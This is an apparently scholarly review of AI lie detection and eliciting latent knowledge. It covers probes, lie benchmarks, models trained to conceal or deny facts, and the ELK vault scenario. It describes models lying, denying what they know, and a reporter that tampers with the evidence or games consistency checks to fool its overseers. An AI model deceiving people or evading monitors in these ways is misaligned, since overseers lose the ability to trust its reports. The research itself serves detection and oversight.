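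In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognize the connection. They built sentences of this kind from 200 claims, attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. The models accepted these sentences less often than a harmless sentence ("…, but that's okay") and more often than an outright contradiction, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the expression of disbelief did not make the models more accepting. But when Robin read the claim aloud from a worksheet and then commented on it, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points, or by 53 if the models reasoned first. For the harmless sentence, acceptance rose by only 15 points, or by 6 with reasoning. The models evidently distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it, and a lie detector needs to make the same distinction to separate lying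 from acting.

This does not show that the models' own assertions express beliefs, because the models were judging someone else. They also did not seem to base their judgements on what a speaker would do. Zheng and colleagues asked the models which sentences Robin would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. When the models reasoned first, they allowed 27 to 58 per cent of the situations in which, by their own account, she would not have said it, depending on the model family. Their reasoning often cited rules about the paradox, and some models mentioned Moore in most of their reasoning.

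A variant of this test could show whether a model keeps track of what a speaker knows. "The cup is to the right of the dog, but I don't believe that the dog is to the left of the cup" is absurd from any competent speaker. "George Orwell is a writer, but I don't believe that Eric Blair is" makes sense from Tom, who doesn't know that they are the same person. A model that tracks what Tom knows should accept his sentence and reject the one about the cup.

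### What models believe in role-play

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing 15 characters from history, such as Charles Darwin. For each character they wrote 120 statements that are false but that the character would probably have believed, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They then used three tests:

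- A truth probe read the model's activations for each statement.
- The researchers put the claim in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and recorded whether the model stood by it.
- They asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, and recorded whether the model reasoned from it.

They compared several ways of giving a model a character. Persona fine-tuning trains it on 300 questions answered in character. Open character training is more thorough and adds training on the model's own descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they included *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, becomes malicious more generally. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The probe scale runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

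| Training | Rise in probe reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The last row uses different falsehoods, and its probe figure covers only those about historical atrocities.)

After persona fine-tuning, the model usually talked like Darwin without believing what he believed. It often withdrew false claims while staying in character, but it stood by 65 per cent of the claims that were true both in the character's time and today. Its false statements were therefore not simple errors. Whether they were lies depends on whether a model playing a character asserts anything, and a user who asked for Darwin would hardly feel deceived. After open character training, the same statements were closer to sincere errors.

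For individual statements, the probe's reading correlated only weakly with whether the model stood by the statement, at 0.21 on average. Wording may be part of the reason. The probe read short, impersonal statements, while the challenge used first-person versions that Sturgeon and colleagues had rewritten to suit the character. If a model's attitude can vary with wording, the two tests may have measured slightly different attitudes.

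Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, so they don't have to decide what a character asserts. They do this because a user who reads that the Moon landing was staged gets the same false information whether the model is lying or playing a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from characters who deny basic facts. Most existing probes separated the two groups well. The researchers then placed the true and the false answers after the same instruction to play the character. One probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?", had ranked honest answers above lies 90 per cent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. With the shared instruction, that fell to 33 per cent, which is worse than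 guessing.

Further tests suggested that many of the probes had learned to recognize whether an answer followed instructions, or how likely the model was to produce it. A new probe, trained to ignore both properties, scored 0.98 in each arrangement. But von Klinski and colleagues had discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so the answers in their data that contradict the assistant's belief are the same ones that are false. A detector of false answers would therefore score as well as a detector of lies.

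### Inconsistency as evidence of a lie

A tester can look for lies by asking a model about a claim in several equivalent wordings and checking whether the answers contradict each other. A contradiction is evidence of lying only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest speakers do, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often.

The studies of separate chats found that honest models often contradict themselves. Some apparent contradictions aren't mistakes. Suppose a model writes a report containing 30 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.9. Its credence that all of them are true should be 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. If someone asks whether everything in the report is true, an honest model should say that it probably isn't, which the person could mistake for an admission of lying.

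A model may also misunderstand the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when X was true than when it was false. With "vaguely remember" it was 50 points higher, and with "seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. The models were often checking X instead of answering the question. When the prompt told them not to check facts, their accuracy on false claims rose from 48 to 81 per cent for "believe" and similar verbs. These questions were about a user's beliefs, but a model could also misread a question about its own.

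A careful liar can be perfectly consistent, because a false story can be as coherent as the true one. A model trying to convince the user that the cup is on the other side of the dog only has to answer every question as if the cup were there.

The following invented numbers illustrate how much these two problems matter. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are lies. A tester asks about each claim again in an equivalent wording and flags every contradiction. A careless liar contradicts itself in 60 per cent of cases and a careful one in 10 per cent. An honest model contradicts itself in 15 per cent of cases if the tester uses all kinds of equivalence, and in 3 per cent if the tester uses only obvious rewordings.

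| Test | Lies flagged, of 20 | Honest answers flagged, of 980 | Share of flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless liar, all kinds of equivalence | 12 | 147 | 8% |
| Careless liar, obvious rewordings only | 12 | 29 | 29% |
| Careful liar, all kinds of equivalence | 2 | 147 | 1% |

In the first row, more than nine out of ten accusations are false, and the tester misses eight lies. Using only obvious rewordings helps a lot, because an honest model is less likely to contradict itself on them. In the last row, a contradiction is slight evidence of honesty, since 2 per cent of all answers are lies but only about 1 per cent of the flagged ones are.

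There is some evidence that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, then reworded them. Deceptive choices flipped much more often than honest ones. This may be partly because the models favored honesty about 80 per cent of the time. If each answer were an independent draw with an 80 per cent chance of honesty, 80 per cent of deceptive answers would flip and only 20 per cent of honest ones. The cause matters little if flipping is used only as a warning sign. A more important limitation is that the study measured whether models *recommend* deception, which they can do without lying themselves.

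Some labeling rules already allow for honest inconsistency. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not treat a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer as deception without further evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. If a model answers neutral questions about a claim inconsistently, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief about the claim and do not count its statement as a lie. This second rule prevents many false alarms, but a model could escape detection by answering the neutral questions inconsistently.

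### How benchmarks decide which answers are lies

Scoring a lie detector requires answers already labeled as honest or as lies, and labeling them requires judging what the model believed.

In the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, a model first makes a statement under pressure, for example while writing publicity for a client. The researchers then ask about the same claim three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. They count the statement as a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other and contradict it. By this measure, the ten models they listed lied in 27 to 63 per cent of cases.

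Another language model reduces each answer to a verdict on the claim, regardless of wording, and a program then compares the verdicts. The benchmark therefore assumes that beliefs do not depend on wording. If a model said under pressure that Eric Blair never published a book, and the neutral questions were all about George Orwell, this procedure could count an honest mistake as a lie.

Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, relies on a similar comparison. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels from this collection that count an answer as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

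Smith and colleagues object that a model that shows a belief in one context may not hold it in another. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false statements were sincere. But with many of the pressure prompts from the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing was nearly always enough to get it to tell the truth. The same kind of label would therefore cover both a model whose belief has changed and one that is role-playing.

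Training a model to say something false does not guarantee that it is lying either. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. So they trained 13 models of their own and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. One group of these models assumes that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

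The belief also affected the models' answers in tasks that did not mention it. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a model has to choose a masculine or feminine verb ending. In tasks like this, models trained from one base model used the gender they had learned 60 per cent of the time, and those trained from a newer one did so 78 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than the answer to another direct question, because the belief appears under different wording and the model has less reason to hide it.

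Detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models trained to lie. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
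| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage, because the researchers had selected those answers for showing the belief in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a model is lying already requires a way to detect its lies, and the test therefore leaves out the hardest cases.

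They also reworded the follow-up question. Probes for "Did you lie?" had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on instructed lies, compared with 0.79 when the question asked whether the answer was honest or truthful. They trained a new probe for each question, so these results do not show how accurate a single probe would be if the wording changed.

### What an evaluation has to specify

To label a model as having asserted something it believed false, an evaluation has to record the exact wording of the assertion and the context in which the tester elicited the belief, including any role or pressure. It also needs evidence that the model held the belief under the wording and context of both the assertion and the neutral question. If the two differ in wording as well as in pressure, either difference could explain a contradiction.

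Suppose a bookshop's chatbot says, under pressure, that Eric Blair never published a book. The tester should ask the neutral question about both "Eric Blair" and "George Orwell". If the chatbot gives the right answer only for "Orwell", the label should be error or undetermined. If it gets both right, the tester still has to find out whether it held the belief under pressure. Smith and colleagues point out that asking directly is unreliable, because a model that is lying will keep lying. An indirect task is better, such as having the chatbot sort letters, including one from Blair, into "authors" and "customers" while it is still under pressure.

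The evaluation should also report results separately for each kind of equivalence. A detector may do well on rewordings that any speaker accepts as equivalent. When the equivalence depends on a count of primes, it may still mislabel every model that hasn't done the count as lying.

### Detection without a theory of belief

Someone who has to decide whether to release a model may think none of this is necessary. If the chatbot tells customers that Blair never published a book, the shop wants it to stop, whether it is lying or mistaken. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *strong hope* for lie detectors, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a *weak hope*, that they will help auditors find bad behavior alongside other tools. To fulfill the weak hope, a detector only has to respond to something that tends to accompany the behavior. They think current methods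 are far from fulfilling the strong hope, but find the weak hope plausible. Smith and colleagues also suggest that it might be more fruitful to detect false statements directly, or to measure whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that someone is testing it.

This approach avoids the dispute over labels, but it can miss the practical difference between a mistaken model and a lying one. A mistaken model should stop making the false statement once it has the right information, while a lying model already had that information. Cooney and colleagues add that a single harmful act is hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence of a harmful goal is a reason to expect further harmful acts.

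A defender of the behavioral approach can reply that these are differences in behavior too. An auditor can tell the chatbot the fact about Orwell's name, for example, and see whether it corrects itself. Smith and colleagues similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do. They accept that several slightly different beliefs may predict the same behavior, and that there may be no fact about which of them the system has. An auditor does not need to choose among the cup and dog sentences if attributing any of them to the model predicts the same behavior.

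If the model's actions do change with the wording, a purely behavioral detector also has to work across those changes. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, reports that all five linear probes tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A pattern that reliably accompanies lies in one set of prompts may therefore accompany honest answers in another. An auditor can find this out only by testing the detector on the kinds of wording it will be used on.

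## Eliciting latent knowledge

A lie detector tests statements, but a model can also mislead people by leaving something out. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model has and can use but does not report when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report such information.

### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and machines. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what a camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a proposed series of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system chooses actions that lead to such videos.

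Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and feeds the camera a picture of the diamond on its pedestal. The two videos look the same, so people would approve of both. But a predictor that correctly predicts the false picture must somehow represent the tampering that produces it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal computations. People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, and have to hope that the reporter will go on answering correctly in others. Two very different reporters would fit the training answers equally well:

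- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when tampering would fool a person. In that case, the human simulator answers that the diamond is in the room. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

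The researchers wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe one plausible way for it to fail. For example, one could penalise complex reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world atom by atom, a reporter that translates from that representation may be even more complex than a human simulator.

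### Penalising inconsistent answers

They also propose comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. A human simulator treats each video separately, so its answers may not make sense together.

In their numerical example, a thief tries to steal the diamond. The vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief, and tampering that makes the diamond look safe also has a 1 per cent chance. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory. X often leads to tampering, and the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X is present. People do not know about this effect, so they still give tampering a probability of 1 per cent.

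When X is present, the camera shows a diamond about half the time. Each time, the human simulator reasons as a person would: either the vault stopped the thief or there was tampering, and the two are equally likely. Over all the situations with X, the reporters' answers come out like this:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
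| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

The human simulator's answers hardly ever include both tampering and a safe diamond. Nothing people know about vaults would lead them to expect this pattern, so a trainer could penalise it.

The penalty relies on what people believe about which events depend on each other, not on the probability axioms. Both rows of the table satisfy those axioms, so a bookmaker could not guarantee a profit against either. Rewording the question would not help much either, because the human simulator would recognise obvious rewordings, as a person does. Rewording might still expose the simulator on equivalences that people miss but the predictor has worked out.

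There is good reason to hope that such a penalty would work, because a reporter has no information about which other situations the trainer will compare, so its false answers would have to be consistent across an enormous number of them. Honest answers might be easier to produce. Christiano and colleagues point to a parallel in complexity theory, where a weak checker can verify far more by questioning two provers that cannot communicate than by questioning one.

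Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that a trainer would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to remove them. The right adjustments depend on how people misjudge the effects of X. The reporter could work this out by running the full predictor many times, but that might take more computation than translating honestly. A model only slightly better than the human one could be enough. If the human model has size N, the better one 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, the reporter can run the better model many times and still use far less computation than a translator. It could even overcorrect, and so score better than the direct translator.

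They also argue more generally that if no false story could pass the checks, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, and nobody would need the predictor. They call their reasoning "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still make honesty the strategy that takes the least computation. The penalty would then work by making false stories take more computation, and how much they take would depend on the predictor.

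### What counts as knowing

The vault is an easy case because the predictor uses the tampering to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows the answer to a question, though they do not define knowledge. The question is about something definite in the world, and the model understands how people use the words in it. Some feature of the model's computation also tracks the answer, and this tracking helps the model do better at its training task.

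These signs do not settle what to say about a model that holds some premises and has never drawn the conclusion, or one that uses a fact for one task but not another. Suppose a vault system's internal state contains the following information:

- The scale under the pedestal has read zero since 2:20.
- If the scale reads zero, the pedestal is empty.
- If the pedestal is empty, the diamond has left the vault.
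- The door log has an encrypted entry with the name of the person who opened the door. The entry and the encryption method together determine the name, but working it out would take a calculation far beyond the system.

Suppose also that the system uses the scale reading to forecast the scale's next reading, but not to answer questions about the diamond. What an elicitor has to return depends on what we mean by knowledge.

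If the system is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from its information, a successful elicitor must return the name as well as the fact that the diamond is gone. No practical elicitor could meet this standard, and failing to return the name would not show that the system was hiding anything.

If the system knows only what it can reach in n steps, the name does not count as knowledge. With n = 2, the elicitor must report that the diamond has gone. With n = 1, it need only report that the pedestal is empty, and the owner has to infer that the diamond has gone. The problem statement suggests a natural limit, since it requires a model that also answers questions to run in about the same time as the original. But an interviewer can get around any limit by putting each answer into the next prompt, which gives the system another n steps, so after a long interview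 the system may report things it did not know at the start.

On the third account, what the system knows depends on the condition of access, as in Elga and Rayo's access tables. The system knows about the zero reading when it forecasts the scale's reading, but not when it answers questions about the diamond. An elicitor must therefore return each piece of information with the condition under which the system can use it. "The diamond is in the vault" could faithfully report what guides the system's answers about the diamond, but it would leave out what guides the forecast.

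| What the system knows | Scale reads zero | Diamond has gone | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that follows from its information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What it can reach in two steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it can use when forecasting the scale | Yes | Only if it can use the other premises there and draws the conclusion | No |
| What it can use when answering about the diamond | No | No | No |

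Someone who wants to know whether the system lied about the diamond needs the last row. The diamond's owner would be better served by an elicitor that pools information from every condition and allows a few steps of reasoning. Such an elicitor could combine premises that are never available to the system at the same time, and so report a theft that the system could not have worked out in any single condition. The warning would still help the owner, but it would be wrong to accuse the system of hiding the theft.

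### Translating between concepts

The direct translator needs a standard for when an internal state of the predictor is equivalent to a human claim. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or not. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that instead represents what is at each position in space, so the translator has to check each position for a diamond. Its answer is right only if "there is a diamond at one of these positions" and "the diamond is in the vault" count as the same claim.

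The translator in this example has to take several of the usual kinds of step. Describing the inside of the vault by its coordinates is a rewording. Going through millions of positions is a long calculation. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator also has to use the fact that a diamond is a certain arrangement of carbon, which is more like knowing that George Orwell is Eric Blair. The translator could not answer under a standard that allowed only obvious steps.

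Sometimes none of the four kinds fits. People once blamed disease on *miasma*, or bad air. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, the predictor represents a virus, and someone asks whether there was miasma. "There was a virus" and "there was miasma" have different meanings, and no proof connects them. "Virus" and "miasma" are also not two names for one thing, because miasma does not exist.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests that the reporter should answer yes if the illness came from whatever usually causes the outbreaks that people explain by miasma, and no if someone poisoned the guests. This replaces equivalence with a looser standard, under which the two claims match if they play the same part in explaining what people observe. The standard's boundaries are fuzzy, and Christiano and colleagues leave such cases out of the core problem.

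They treat a question about a chair in much the same way. If someone has secretly replaced a chair with a copy, one small piece at a time, there may be no clear answer to whether it is still the same chair. But it would plainly be false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A reporter can correctly explain why the chair looks the same without deciding whether it is the same chair.

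The looser standard does not support formulation invariance. Suppose the predictor has a credence of 0.9 that there was a virus. A reporter need not give exactly 0.9 to "there was miasma", because someone who believes in miasma may also expect airing the room to cure everyone. The reporter can still be required to give the same answer to "Was there miasma?" and "Was miasma present?", since these are the same question reworded in the human's own language.

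### Models that answer wrongly or deny what they know

Experiments on elicitation need a model that demonstrably has knowledge it does not output. In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models answered correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and made systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 31 = 66.

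In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a true answer above a false one. Probes that had learned Bob's labels scored 0.53, and probes trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe in the hardest test scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. Information about which answers were true was evidently still in the activations when the model answered as Bob.

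Consistency contributed little to this result. The best probe learned from labels, while contrast-consistent search, which rewards answers that are consistent under negation, recovered 54 per cent. Because the method needs no labels, the researchers could also train it on all the questions, including Bob's, but it then recovered only 15 per cent. With many different question templates, its recovery on Mistral 7B, one of the models, fell from 67 per cent to about zero, while that of the best probe trained on labels fell only from 87 to 83. The method's advantage was that its probes rarely switched to predicting the model's output.

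It is less clear that all these models *used* the truth when they answered as Bob. Someone judging sums Bob's way might well work out the true sum first. But Bob judges whether a review is favourable by looking for words on a list, which requires no view about what the reviewer thought. A probe that finds the right answer about a review may be reading information that the model doesn't use when it answers as Bob.

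Later experiments used models trained to conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model could only have inferred it. Both questioning the model and examining its internal states revealed the word.

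In a second test, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact in their work but deny knowing it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue, with no consistency condition. On the access account, a good explanation is that the new opening puts the model in a state where the information can reach its answer.

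*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that looks for internal features that carry knowledge, uses causal tests to check that they are not merely correlated with it, and then elicits the knowledge. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model had the knowledge, since a wrong answer may come from ignorance.

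*Split Personality Training* (2026) makes the reporter a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states. As with the vault, if people can check the persona's reports only in situations they understand, training may produce a persona that tells them what they would believe anyway.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw out what a pretrained model knows by fine-tuning it on labels that it had produced itself. They score a set of labels D by

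U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures *mutual predictability*. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label when given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets their relative weight.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

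These are the accuracies after fine-tuning, with Llama 3.1 models of 8 or 70 billion parameters:

| Task | Model's own labels | Benchmark or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
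| Guessing whether a man wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not given |

On the last task, human judges were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the method elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels.

How much of this was due to consistency depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task, but on the task of comparing replies, the search nearly always ended up giving every example the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability was responsible for most of the result, and that the consistency rule mainly prevented the search from giving every example the same label.

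Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came to a different view in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), which tested simpler methods built from parts of the original method. Showing a model examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with correct labels in the prompt. Using the model's predictions as examples for the next round, and making them consistent each time, recovered 83 to 100 per cent. These two techniques helped most in their tests, and neither optimises mutual predictability directly.

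They also found that the consistency rule in the test on misconceptions leaked information about the truth. The rule required two answers to a question to get the same label if the answer key gave them the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces the model to accept all four or reject all four. If the model is sure that one is wrong, the rule makes it label the other three correctly too. Consistency helped somewhat here, but only because of this leak. Accuracy fell little without the rule, so the leak cannot explain most of the result.

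Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the full method. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent. Knowing when to stop would have required correct labels.

The method can find only concepts that are already salient in the model. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this dependence theoretically. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of behaviours, and proves that optimising it succeeds when the model's prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. If many people share a mistake, a model of human text may give the mistaken labels a higher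 probability than the true ones.

### A consistent set of wrong answers

Suppose a method labels four political claims by their politics instead of their truth, accepting whatever comes from the left:

| Claim | Politics | In fact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | True | True |
| B | Left | False | True |
| C | Right | True | False |
| D | Right | False | False |

Two of the four labels are wrong. The negation of each claim gets the opposite label. If the claims are logically independent, A and B could both have been true while C and D were false. The labels therefore describe a possible situation and extend without contradiction to every combination of the claims with "and", "or" and "not". Rewording a claim does not change its politics, so it does not change the label. Anyone who notices the pattern can also predict each label from the others. A penalty on many related claims and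 rephrasings, like the one Hess and Levine propose, would be zero.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in practice in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and another, uncorrelated label for political stance. They asked for accuracy, but nearly every method, including contrast-consistent search and the repeated use of a model's own predictions, produced labels that matched political stance better than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

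They also added a character to maths problems who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that these methods follow whichever feature is most prominent to the model. Following a character's opinion is particularly worrying because it makes a method behave rather like the human simulator.

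Consistency can also produce confident answers where there is nothing to know. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping that methods would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the values. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task was about equally confident about both.

Labels from an easier subject can help to rule out the wrong pattern. In a test on computer commands, most methods were poor at ranking safe commands above malicious ones when nearly all their training examples were safe. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Christiano and colleagues started from this strategy. The test could measure its success because people knew which commands were malicious, whereas in the vault, the cases that matter are those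 where people would give the wrong answer themselves.
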